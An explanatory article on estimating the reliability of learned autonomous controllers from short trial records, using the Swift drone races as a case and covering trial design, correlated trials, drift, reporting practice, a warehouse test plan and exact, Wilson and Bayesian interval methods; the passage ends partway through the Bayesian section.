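# Judging the reliability of learned autonomous controllers from few trials

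## What a short trial record leaves unknown

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a program that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers train it on recorded data or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. Learned controllers fly drones, drive cars and move robot arms. Before relying on one, people need to estimate how often it will fail, and the most direct evidence is a record of physical trials. A trial is one complete attempt at the task, such as a landing, a grasp or a race, from a chosen starting condition to a recorded outcome. The record often contains perhaps five, twenty or fifty trials, but its readers want to know about the thousands of attempts that will follow.

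Evaluators want to know a controller's success rate, the long-run share of trials that would succeed under stated conditions. A short trial record gives only the share that succeeded in the trials run. With few trials, these two numbers can differ widely, and even a perfectly known success rate applies only to the stated conditions. The racing drone Swift illustrates both difficulties because its builders published the causes of its losses along with its wins.

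### The Swift races

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a course of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that flies such a course using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Swift's perception system estimates where the drone is, partly by detecting the corners of the gates in the camera image. A small neural network, the control policy, converts that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

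The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Progress towards the next gate, a camera angle that kept the gate in view, and smooth commands increased the reward; a crash reduced it and ended the attempt. Training ran for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The team then flew three real runs, about 50 seconds in total, measured how the real drone and its sensors differed from the simulated ones, added those differences to the simulator, and trained the policy further.

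The races took place between 5 and 13 June 2022 in an airport hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Challenge Accepted*. A professional pilot from outside the team designed the track, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Three human champions had one week to practise on it. Their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion. The first drone to finish three laps won each race. A pilot could continue after a crash if the drone still worked, and if both drones crashed and could not continue, the one that had got farther won.

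| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Swift's losses | Opponent's best race time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 4 | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 3 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 3 | 21.160 s |
| All three | 25 | 15 | 10 | 17.956 s |

Swift's best race time was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than Vanover's. Of its ten losses, four came from a collision with the opponent, four from a collision with a gate, and two from flying more slowly than the human.

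This work dates from 2022 and 2023. Autonomous drone racing has advanced since then, most visibly in 2025, when a drone beat human champions at an independently organised tournament in Abu Dhabi. Swift is useful here because its record is small enough to analyse by hand.

### Four questions for 25 races

People try to answer at least four questions from a record like this one: how often the controller succeeds under the conditions tested, what its best run shows, what it would do under untested conditions, and what an opponent could do after studying it and adapting. The 25 races provide much more evidence on some of these questions than on others.

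Twenty-five races are too few to estimate precisely how often Swift wins. It won 15 of them (60%), which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run rate anywhere from about 39% to 79%. Kaufmann and colleagues correctly noted that Swift won most of its races against each pilot, but one reversed result against Vanover or Bitmatta would have given that pilot the majority.

The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Whether Swift wins depends on the other pilot's flying as well as its own. If success instead means completing three laps without hitting anything, Swift succeeded in at most 17 of the 25 races, because eight of its losses involved a collision. The number may be lower, since the rules allow a drone to crash and still win. The team also recorded 483 single laps by Swift during practice and racing. These laps had a lower average time and varied less than any human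 pilot's. This sample is much larger, but it includes only completed laps, so it can't show how often Swift crashed.

The interval of 39% to 79% depends on the races being independent trials, meaning that their outcomes shared no common cause beyond the controller and the stated conditions. This assumption is doubtful for almost any physical test. Here, the same three people flew against Swift repeatedly and could improve with practice, and all the races took place in one building within nine days. In the extreme case where the light in the hangar on a given day determined the result of every race that day, the 25 races would contain no more information than nine independent ones, and the correct interval would be much wider.

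Hardware can also make the outcome of one trial depend on another. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) reports that the flexible camera mount on a racing drone regularly shifted after an impact or a repair, which changed the angle between camera and body. The team corrected for this by flying the course with one of its safer controllers and recalculating the angle from the images. Without such a correction, one crash makes the next more likely, and a tester who treats the two as independent overestimates how much evidence they provide.

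Swift's best race time of 17.465 seconds shows that the drone could fly that fast on that track, but not how often it would do so again. The comparison with the best human time is also slightly uneven, because Swift had 25 races in which to set its record and Vanover had nine, and more attempts give more chances of an exceptional one. Swift's speed was not an accident, since it left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before the humans on average and flew tighter turns, and both advantages are repeatable. But the same policy also flew into gates, and the fastest time doesn't indicate how often.

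### Conditions nobody tested

A controller's operational domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to be used. If Swift's domain is defined narrowly, as one track in one hangar under steady light against one other drone, the 25 races cover it tolerably well. But the domain could also be drone racing in general, which Guido de Croon of Delft University of Technology considered when he commented on the result in *Nature*. In a passage quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI quadcopter has beaten human champions at drone racing* (2023), he listed wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other racing drones among the things an autonomous drone would have to handle to beat human pilots in any racing environment. The Zurich races tested almost none of these.

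Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of conditions in training or testing and the mix met in use. Swift's perception system relied on the track looking as it had during training, and Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledged that the system could fail if it did not. The University of Zurich said the drone failed when there was too much light in the room. Leonard Bauersfeld, one of the builders, told Michigan Public that when a rival bumps the drone, "it has no idea how to handle this and crashes". The team had not trained Swift to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot can hit something at full speed and carry on if the hardware survives.

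A simulated experiment from the same paper shows how abruptly performance can drop. The team compared Swift with three other racing controllers: a learned policy trained in an idealised simulator, a learned policy trained with randomly varied physics and sensor readings (a standard way of making a policy more tolerant), and a conventional controller that used a model of the drone to follow a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the course in the idealised simulator, and the conventional controller was the fastest. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor noise, none of the three alternatives to Swift could finish a single lap.

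Swift's approach succeeded in every setting, but it had real flight data on the discrepancies being tested, and its team said the comparison was not entirely fair. When the other controllers received the same data on sensor noise, they completed more of the track, though still not reliably. The size of the drop in performance between settings is what matters for a trial record. Even after watching any of the three controllers fly a hundred perfect laps in the first setting, a tester would not have known how it would perform in the next.

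### An opponent who adapts

An opponent can respond to the drone's weaknesses, unlike light or wind. At each step Swift's policy received 31 numbers, none of them about the opponent: 15 for the drone's own position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its previous command. Swift therefore flew for the fastest expected time whatever the state of the race. Kaufmann and colleagues pointed out that it may therefore take too much risk when ahead and too little when behind, while a human with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the chance of a crash.

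Swift's four losses from collisions with the opponent suggest a tactic. A pilot who is slightly ahead could gain from contact if he can fly on afterward and Swift cannot. The races don't show whether this would work, because each champion had only seven or nine races to learn Swift's weaknesses. Swift's 60% win rate was against pilots with that much experience of it. A pilot who studied the drone for a season might do much better, and the 25 races don't set an upper limit on the improvement.

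A January 2026 match in Abu Dhabi against a different autonomous drone gives some idea of what adaptation looks like. According to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026), the human champion Minchan Kim and the drone had four wins each in a best-of-nine final when the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Kim had often let the drone take the early lead and flown clean, measured lines behind it, which helped him on the rare occasions when it crashed, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, an Arabic-language report. A pilot can try this without knowing anything about the software, but one match won five to four is weak evidence that Kim's patience made the difference.

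### Why the record stays short

More flights would help resolve these unknowns, but they would be expensive. If each of Swift's races lasted about 18 seconds, the whole contest amounted to seven and a half minutes of flight. It required three champions, a week of practice for them, a purpose-built track and a hangar. Most of the expense of a physical trial comes from such arrangements, which do not shrink much as the number of trials grows.

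Crash damage also makes trials more expensive, so they are scarce when a failure can destroy the system being tested. A policy crashes constantly early in learning, and the University of Zurich listed saving drones as one benefit of training in simulation. Later crashes are rarer but come at worse times. Stavrow Bahnam, a member of the team that won in Abu Dhabi in 2025, told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) that after a crash the team could not spend as long as it wanted on repair and recalibration and had to reuse the drone.

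A trial record may also combine results from different versions of a controller. Robin Ferede, from the same team, told ESA that they fine-tuned the network between individual runs of the final tournament. This is a sensible way to win a tournament, but it makes reliability harder to estimate. A retrained network is strictly speaking a new controller, so earlier flights count towards its record only if we assume that the retraining changed nothing important.

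Simulated trials cost almost nothing and can run into the millions, but errors in the simulator affect their results. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated completion times closely matched real ones. Safety assessors most need the crash rate, which the simulation predicted less well because it did not accurately reproduce the errors in vision-based position estimates that sometimes caused real crashes.

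### Between the tested points

Engineers have always tested at a few points and reasoned about the rest. A short record is a special problem for learned controllers because engineers have less to base that reasoning on.

Swift's drone also carried an older kind of controller, an open-source flight program that converted the neural network's desired thrust and rotation into motor commands using a feedback formula with fixed terms. People wrote its rules, and anyone can read them, including oddities such as resetting one term when the throttle is cut and giving priority to rotation when the motors reach their limit. Kaufmann and colleagues could reproduce its motor commands in simulation with less than 1% error. An engineer can work out what this program will do at a throttle setting that nobody has flown.

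The policy above it offers no such starting point. It has two layers of 128 nodes, which with 31 inputs and 4 outputs comes to roughly 21,000 adjustable numbers. An optimisation set those numbers by rewarding fast flight through the states that happened to arise in simulation. A computer can calculate the policy's output for any given input, but nobody wrote down a rule from which its behaviour in other states would follow. The policy sends about a hundred commands a second, or some 1,750 in a race, and each one alters what the sensors pick up next, so a small departure early on can take the drone into states that training never reached. The gate detector, itself a neural network, is harder still to reason about, because its inputs are whole camera images and no one can list the images a racetrack might produce.

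The conventional controller in the simulated comparison failed as completely as the learned ones, and a controller does not deserve trust merely because it was designed. But an engineer could have better anticipated the conventional controller's failure. It relied on an explicit model of how the drone moves, so an engineer can identify the assumption, measure how far a real drone departs from it, and expect trouble in proportion. The policy trained on randomly varied conditions was supposed to tolerate such departures, but it failed anyway. An engineer could not tell from its weights or training procedure which departures it would survive without flying it under those conditions.

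## Stating the claim and designing the trials

Engineers can deduce little about a learned controller from its construction, so most of the evidence has to come from trials. How strong a claim the trials can support depends on what the tester decides before the first one. A tester who defines failure or chooses the number of trials after seeing some results will tend, even unintentionally, to favour the controller.

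### The claim

A testable claim specifies the event that counts as failure, the unit of exposure, the operational domain, a rate and a confidence level. For example, trials could test the claim "At 95% confidence, the arm drops or misplaces an item in fewer than 5% of picks from mixed bins at station 4." They could not test "The arm is 95% reliable" because it gives only a rate.

Failure needs a careful definition because observers can disagree about the same trial. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three of the group watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot poured the ice, hesitated, then set the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of them called this a failure and one called it a success. The group recommends a criterion that covers the whole sequence, including the cup standing upright at the end. The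 designer of the behaviour should write the criterion and somebody else should apply it, because a person who didn't write it will notice where the wording is ambiguous. *F4R* (2026), which presents a way for robots to improve from their own failures, sensibly adds that the result must stay stable after the robot lets go and that a doubtful outcome counts as a failure.

Time limits also affect what counts as a failure. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, tested four publicly available controllers on moving items from one bin to another. Between 64% and 89% of each controller's runs ended because time ran out. Arkhangelskiy treated these runs as slow, since the robot was still working, and used "hard failure" only for lost items, items left where they had dropped, and safety stops. A warehouse with a lorry waiting would count the timeouts as failures, and its failure rate from the same videos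 would be many times higher. Different kinds of hard failure should also be counted separately if their consequences differ. The controller that dropped the most items out of reach (5.7% of its items) never triggered a safety stop, while another triggered one in 12.2% of its runs.

An attempt is the natural unit of exposure for a task with a clear beginning and end, while hours or miles suit a machine that works continuously. The units are not interchangeable. A robot arm that fails in 1% of picks fails about once an hour at 100 picks an hour and about twice an hour at 200, though its reliability per pick hasn't changed.

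The claimed failure rate and the confidence level together determine the minimum number of trials. Under the zero-failure rule, the highest plausible failure rate after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. A claim of "below 5%" therefore needs about 60 trials without a failure, and a claim of "below 1%" needs about 300. A tester who can run only 50 trials can tell in advance that they won't be enough to support either claim.

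### Fixing the controller and the number of trials

The claim applies to one controller on one set of hardware, so the tester records the version of the network and its supporting software, the gripper, the camera mount and the calibration, and keeps them all fixed during the trials. If a repair changes the controller's behaviour, the tester restarts the trial count.

The claim is also about one trained network, not the method that produced it. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data with real robots, states that each policy in its real-world plots came from a single training run, so the error bars cover random variation in the evaluation but not in the training. Those error bars are enough for somebody buying one frozen controller, but an operator who plans to retrain every month needs evidence from several trained versions.

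Testers also need to set the number of trials before they start. A tester who stops after a good streak will overstate the success rate, unless the stopping rule comes from a sequential test, which accounts for checking the results after every trial.

### Choosing starting conditions

For a claim about reliability, the most useful way to choose starting conditions is to draw them at random from the conditions of use, so that the observed success rate estimates the rate in use. This requires a source to draw from, such as a log of past orders or routes, and a random-number generator, because an operator who tries to put an object down "anywhere" will favor some positions out of habit.

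In a stratified draw, the tester divides the domain into categories, such as boxes, bags and bottles, and draws a set number of cases at random from each. This guarantees trials in categories that a simple draw might miss, and lets the tester estimate a separate rate for each category. The raw total does not estimate the rate in use, because the tester chose the mix of categories. Estimating that rate requires weighting each category's rate by its share of real use.

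With a fixed grid, the tester repeats the same chosen cases every time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used one to compare two controllers at folding a shirt, with five attempts from each of five starting positions. Controller A succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts and controller B in 20. Both succeeded every time from three of the positions, but from the other two, A succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and B in 5 of 10. A tester could therefore have reported 30% or 100% for A by choosing different positions. A laundry can't work out how often A would fold its shirts successfully from the 72% A scored over the whole grid, unless it also knows how often each position occurs there.

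A grid of hard cases also doesn't estimate the rate in use. Its result can be treated as a worst case only if the cases the tester considers hard are the ones the controller performs badly on. In Arkhangelskiy's trials, moving the camera to the side of the table opposite the destination bin cut one controller's completion rate by 22 percentage points, and few people would have listed that as a hard case.

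Fixed grids of starting positions are good for detecting change. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, controller A succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four such positions. After their lab was reorganised, they ran it eight more times from the same four positions, and it failed every time. Because the positions matched, an unlucky draw of positions could not explain the failures, and the team suspected that something in the room had changed.

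*Mulligan* draws 50 starting states from a scrambled Sobol sequence, a partly random method that spreads points evenly over a range. It uses none of these states to collect training data, and it runs every policy in a round from the same 50. Even coverage gives a good comparison between policies and a fair average over the range. That average matches average performance in real use only if real use also covers the range evenly.

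### When trials resemble one another

Even with randomly drawn starting conditions, trials can share other conditions that affect their results, as Swift's races in one hangar did. One operator may place every object at the same helpful angle. A weak battery or a knocked camera affects every trial until someone corrects the problem.

Researchers who test teaching methods on whole classes have the same problem, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives their standard correction, the design effect:

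design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group, such as a session, and ρ is the within-group correlation. At ρ = 0, two trials from the same group are no more alike than two from different groups, and at ρ = 1, every trial in a group has the same outcome. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

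Suppose a tester runs 50 trials in 5 sessions of 10, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 50 trials are worth about 18. If 30 of the 50 succeeded, the approximate 95% margin around the 60% success rate grows from 14 percentage points either way to 23. Spreading the same 50 trials over more sessions recovers much of the loss:

| Arrangement of 50 trials | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.7 |
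|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sessions of 10 | 34 | 18 | 7 |
| 10 sessions of 5 | 42 | 28 | 13 |
| 25 sessions of 2 | 48 | 42 | 29 |
| 50 sessions of 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Adding trials to the same five sessions helps much less. However many trials the tester runs in those sessions, the equivalent number of independent trials can't exceed the number of sessions divided by ρ, which is 25 in this example.

ρ is hard to know. In education most values lie between 0 and 0.2, though the range is wide. Robot data are scarce, but Arkhangelskiy measured 0.66 to 0.71 for the times taken to move items within a single run. With about 4.4 items per run, the formula gives a design effect above 3. The correlation was weaker for whether the robot had moved an item by a given time, and Arkhangelskiy fitted a design effect of about 2.25 for that outcome. Items in one run share a starting scene, so whole trials in one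 session may well be less alike than items in one run. Five sessions are too few to estimate ρ from the results, so the tester should either assume a cautious value beforehand or treat each session as a single observation.

Trials on the same object form a group in the same way. Fifty attempts at grasping one mug give a good estimate of performance on that mug, but as evidence about mugs in general they are one group of 50, and at ρ = 0.5 they count as about two independent trials. Claims about unseen objects therefore need many objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that only 40 reported the number of unseen objects tested, and half of those used ten or fewer. It proposes 20 objects with five attempts each for a first screening, and 93 objects for a claim accurate to ten percentage points. These proposed numbers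 come from calculation, and nobody has yet run the full protocol.

### Google's five months of moving dice

Sessions can differ even when nobody changes anything on purpose. *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes an experiment at Google in which two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another. The robots made about 33,000 attempts over more than five months, with the same software and learned model throughout. The team compared the success rate in earlier periods with that of the last two weeks, correcting for differences between operators.

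If performance had been steady, nearly all the 95% confidence intervals for the change from baseline would have included zero, but only one did. The model seemed to perform best in weeks 13 and 14 and worst in weeks 9 and 10. A team that had tested an old model in the bad weeks and a new one in the good weeks would have reported an improvement even if the two models were identical. More trials would not have prevented this error, because the intervals would have narrowed around a real difference in performance that the model did not cause.

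Bose and Kuang then sorted the same trials into the same number of groups at random instead of by date, and the intervals included zero. Random sorting almost guarantees this result, so the main finding is the drift, and the reshuffle only illustrates how randomizing corrects for it. Several other robot tasks showed the same pattern. Bose and Kuang mention that bumps, wear, lighting and battery charge can alter results, but they don't trace the drift to any one of them.

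Interleaving the controllers, by running them in random order within the same session, makes the drift affect them all about equally. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a manual procedure for this. The evaluator arranges the objects to match a reference image laid over the live camera view, then runs every controller once from that arrangement in random order, resetting the scene each time, before moving to the next arrangement. The evaluator does not know which controller is running, so cannot favour one when placing objects or judging results. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same procedure and notes that the operator's attention also drifts. Blinding can be incomplete, though. Arkhangelskiy's operators did not know which controller they were running, but the person who later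 annotated the videos could recognise controllers by how they moved.

Interleaving protects a comparison between controllers from drift, but it doesn't make either controller's own success rate trustworthy. Bose and Kuang warn that the absolute rate depends, to an unknown degree, on conditions when the team measured it. To estimate one controller's reliability, a tester has to spread the trials over many days so that they sample the drift too.

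Drift also cancels only if it affects both controllers equally. With the camera and the destination bin on the same side of the table, NVIDIA's GR00T completed 58% of Arkhangelskiy's task and Physical Intelligence's OpenPI 51%. With them on opposite sides, GR00T completed 36% and OpenPI 45%. Interleaving would give a fair comparison in either arrangement, but which controller did better would depend on the arrangement.

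### What to record, and what papers record

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend that evaluators record how a controller fails by filling in a rubric during the trial, with yes-or-no questions about each step. One of their controllers served a pancake in only 4 of 23 attempts, but the rubric shows that it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It nearly always failed at lifting the pancake afterwards.

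Controllers with similar success rates can have different faults. Two controllers succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts to put an energy bar on a tray. Six of the first controller's seven failures were missed or dropped grasps. The second grasped the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. An engineer would fix these faults in different places, and a user might tolerate only one of them.

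The published report, on their advice, should give:

- the success criterion in full, and raw counts as well as percentages
- the dates of the trials, and whether the controllers ran in the same sessions
- the starting conditions and how they relate to the training data
- a statistical measure of uncertainty
- a description of common and surprising failures

They also urge researchers to release the recordings. As Abuelsamen points out, they set no minimum number, so a team could follow all this advice with ten trials.

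The Toyota study, from the institute where most of Kress-Gazit's co-authors work, follows it most fully. It used 50 physical starting conditions per task, with rubrics and blind evaluators. Separate reviewers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases, so the scoring also has an error rate. *Mulligan* fixed its criteria in advance, gave intervals and released video of every evaluation run behind its comparisons. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 30 trials per task with criteria, raw counts and intervals. *NoTVLA* (2025) ran 20 physical trials per task and left the intervals out of its tables to save space, but cautions that they would be wide.

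Most papers do not describe their protocols this carefully. Arkhangelskiy examined 13 well-known robot-learning papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. In Abuelsamen's survey, 98 of the 113 papers stated a success criterion, but no two used the same one. Of the 89 that tested a physical robot, 19 did not report how many trials they ran. About two thirds of the papers from 2025 onwards gave a trial count, compared with three fifths of earlier papers, and the typical count had not grown since 2024. The survey may slightly understate how much the papers reported, because it treats any number it did not find as unreported.

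### A test plan for a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot arm picks ordered goods from a storage bin and puts them in a shipping carton. The warehouse wants to start a pilot with a worker nearby and will accept a failure rate of up to 5%.

The exact form of the zero-failure rule requires 59 independent trials without a failure. The plan runs three trials a day and assumes a correlation of 0.1 between trials on the same day, which gives a design effect of 1.2 and raises the requirement to 71. Multiplying by the design effect is a rule of thumb, but a reasonable one for planning. Rounding up to whole days gives 72 trials over 24 days. If the warehouse ran all 72 on one day, they would provide about as much information as nine independent trials.

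A good robot will often fail the test. An arm with a true failure rate of 1% has only about an even chance of completing 72 picks without a failure. A bad robot can also pass if its owner keeps repeating the test, since an arm with a failure rate of 5% will pass up to one time in 20. The plan therefore requires the tester to disclose earlier attempts.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 95% confidence, the arm fails in fewer than 5% of picks under the conditions below. |
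| Trial | One pick, from the moment the system issues the order to the recorded outcome. |
| Failure | After 30 seconds the ordered item is not lying undamaged in the right carton, or the arm has dropped something, added an extra item, triggered a safety stop or needed help. Doubtful cases count as failures. |
| Operational domain | Station 4, day shift, normal lighting, items up to 2 kg from the current catalogue. The claim excludes night work and products that join the catalogue later. |
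| Controller | One recorded version of the network, supporting software, gripper, camera mount and calibration. Any change restarts the count. |
| Starting conditions | Before the first trial, a script draws 72 order lines at random from last month's log and three random times for each of 24 working days. Popular products may appear more than once. |
| Staff | Shift workers follow their usual rota and fill the bins as usual. Developers stay away from the station. |
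| Scoring | Someone outside the development team scores each video and records the type of failure. A second person rescores a quarter of the videos. |
| Drift check | Each morning the arm makes two fixed reference picks, which do not count towards the 72. |
| Void trials | Only a power cut or building alarm voids a trial. The next order line on a reserve list replaces it. |
| Stopping | The test runs to 72 picks whatever the results, unless the arm endangers someone, in which case it stops and the arm fails. |
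| Decision | No failures in 72 picks supports the claim. With one or more, the arm has not met it. |
| Report | Counts for each day, every failure described, scoring disagreements, void trials, videos, and all earlier attempts at this test with any version of the controller. |

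## Bounding a success rate from a handful of trials

The method that gives the warehouse plan its minimum of 59 independent trials without a failure also works for records that contain failures. For any assumed true success rate, a tester can calculate the probability that a controller would produce a record at least as good as the one observed. The lower the assumed rate, the lower this probability. At 95% confidence, the lower bound is the rate at which the probability is exactly 5%.

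For k successes in n independent trials, the lower bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = k, k + 1, …, n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. Statisticians call the solution the exact bound, or the Clopper-Pearson bound after the two people who published it in 1934. Standard software computes it with one line of code.

The lower bound exceeds the true success rate only when the controller does so well in the trials that its chance of doing at least that well was 5% or less. This happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the true success rate and however few the trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a procedure for certifying learned controllers without looking inside them, uses exact bounds for this reason.

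The 95% describes the method, not any single result. If many testers each ran their own trials and computed a lower bound, at least 95% of them would get one at or below the true success rate. None of them could tell from their own trials whether their bound was too high.

### Records without a failure

When every trial succeeds, the sum has only one term, pⁿ, and the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n). *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) includes the same formula in its method for comparing two robot policies on matched scenarios, to bound how often one policy succeeds and the other fails. One learned controller succeeded in 5 of 5 trials against a human pilot in simulated air combat, for which the formula gives a lower bound of 54.9%. A controller that fails 45% of the time would still succeed in all five trials in about one test out of 20.

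The zero-failure rule is the same calculation turned round to give the number of trials. If the failure rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. For this to be 5% or less,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small f the bottom is close to −f, which gives the approximation 3/n.

A tester can also decide in advance to tolerate a failure or two, at the price of more trials:

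| To support a failure rate below | Trials with no failures | Trials with at most 1 failure | Trials with at most 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Good controllers are more likely to pass the longer tests. A controller that fails 1% of the time has a 55% chance of passing the 59-trial test for a failure rate below 5%, a 76% chance of passing the 93-trial test and an 87% chance of passing the 124-trial test. A controller that fails 5% of the time has no more than a 5% chance of passing each of the three tests.

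The tester has to choose the column before starting. Suppose someone plans 59 trials, sees one failure, and continues to 93 trials hoping to see no more. A controller with a 5% failure rate now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, so physical testing alone becomes impractical for very low rates.

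### One-sided and two-sided figures

Swift won 15 of its 25 races. A two-sided interval gives both how low and how high its long-run win rate could be. The exact version splits the 5% chance of error equally between the ends. If the true rate were 38.7%, Swift would win 15 or more of 25 races 2.5% of the time, and if it were 78.9%, Swift would win 15 or fewer 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 39% to 79%.

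The interval includes 50%, so the races don't show that Swift was better than an even match for these pilots. A fair coin tossed 25 times comes up heads at least 15 times in 21% of attempts. If Swift had kept winning 60% of its races, ruling out an even match at the 5% level would have taken about 80 races, with 48 wins.

A one-sided 95% lower bound puts the whole 5% at one end, so it is higher than the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval from the same trials. For 5 successes in 5 trials, the one-sided bound is 54.9% and the two-sided one is 47.8%. For 20 in 20, the figures are 86.1% and 83.2%. If one supplier reports a two-sided 83.2% for 20 perfect trials and another reports a one-sided 84.7% for 18, the second controller appears more reliable even though it succeeded in fewer trials.

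Both one-sided bounds and two-sided intervals are legitimate if the tester chooses between them in advance. A buyer who only needs to know whether a controller is good enough should use a one-sided bound, because only a low success rate would be a reason to reject it. Switching after seeing the results raises the error rate. For example, a tester might plan a two-sided interval for five trials but use the one-sided bound if all five succeed. When the true success rate is just under 54.9%, this tester will be wrong about 7% of the time instead of at most 5%.

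### Why the textbook interval fails

Many introductory statistics courses teach a simpler interval. With p̂ for the observed success rate, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This formula assumes that the observed rate varies around the true one in a bell curve, and estimates the curve's width from the observed rate. For 15 successes in 25 trials it gives 41% to 79%, which is reasonable. For 20 out of 20 it gives 100% to 100%, because p̂(1 − p̂) is zero. For 19 out of 20 the upper end is 104.6%.

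These results matter because a good controller often succeeds in every trial of a short test. A controller with a true success rate of 95% succeeds in all of 20 trials 36% of the time, and the formula then wrongly puts its success rate at exactly 100%. Across all possible outcomes, the supposed 95% interval includes the true rate in only about 64% of such tests.

Adding trials improves the textbook confidence interval less than one would expect. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often this interval includes the true rate and found that the frequency changes erratically with the number of trials. When the true rate is 50%, a nominal 95% interval includes it 95.1% of the time for 17 trials, 90.4% for 18 and 91.9% for 40. When the true failure rate is 0.5%, the interval includes it 94.5% of the time for 591 trials and 79.2% for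 592.

The second jump comes from records with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all records. With 591 trials, one failure gives an interval that reaches just above 0.5%. With 592, the interval stops just below 0.5%, so all of these records become errors at once. Some textbooks tell students to use the formula only when they expect at least five successes and five failures. Forty trials at a 50% success rate easily meet this condition, but the interval is still wrong about 8% of the time.

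### Wilson's interval

Edwin Wilson published a better approximation in 1927. It keeps the bell curve, but for each candidate success rate it uses the width that this candidate would produce, and the interval consists of the candidates within 1.96 widths of the observed rate. Solving for the two ends, with z = 1.96, gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval for 15 successes in 25 trials is 40.7% to 76.6%, slightly narrower than the exact interval. For 20 out of 20 it is 83.9% to 100%, whereas the textbook formula gives 100% to 100%. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed a simpler version that adds two successes and two failures to the record, then applies the textbook formula. It turns 15 out of 25 into 17 out of 29 and gives 40.7% to 76.5%.

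Wilson's interval is common in recent robotics papers. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists it for every possible result from 10 trials. The list shows how little 10 trials can establish, since 5 successes give an interval of 24% to 76% and 10 successes give 72% to 100%. *PACER* (2026), on robots that disassemble electronic equipment, uses it for 20 trials per component and describes the intervals as wide.

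Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer Wilson's interval to the exact one. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user needs the error rate never to exceed the stated one. For 20 trials at a true success rate of 95%, the exact interval includes the true rate 98.4% of the time, more often than the tester asked for, and Wilson's includes it 92.5% of the time. For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, along with a Bayesian interval described below.

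The advice to use Wilson's interval suits a researcher who publishes many intervals and wants about 95% of them to be right. A safety assessor is usually more worried that the one bound they have is too optimistic. After 5 successes in 5 trials, Wilson's lower limit is 56.6%, but a controller whose true success rate is just below that would succeed in all five trials 5.8% of the time. That is more than double the 2.5% that a two-sided 95% interval is meant to allow at each end. For a pass-or-fail decision on a short record, the exact bound is safer, and the extra width is a modest drawback.

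### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about the success rate before the trials, and updates it with the results. When each trial either succeeds or fails, the usual prior is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. After k successes in n trials, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so the prior acts rather like an earlier record of a successes and b failures.

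Two priors are popular when the tester has no particular belief about the success rate. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives equal weight to every rate from 0 to 100%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%.

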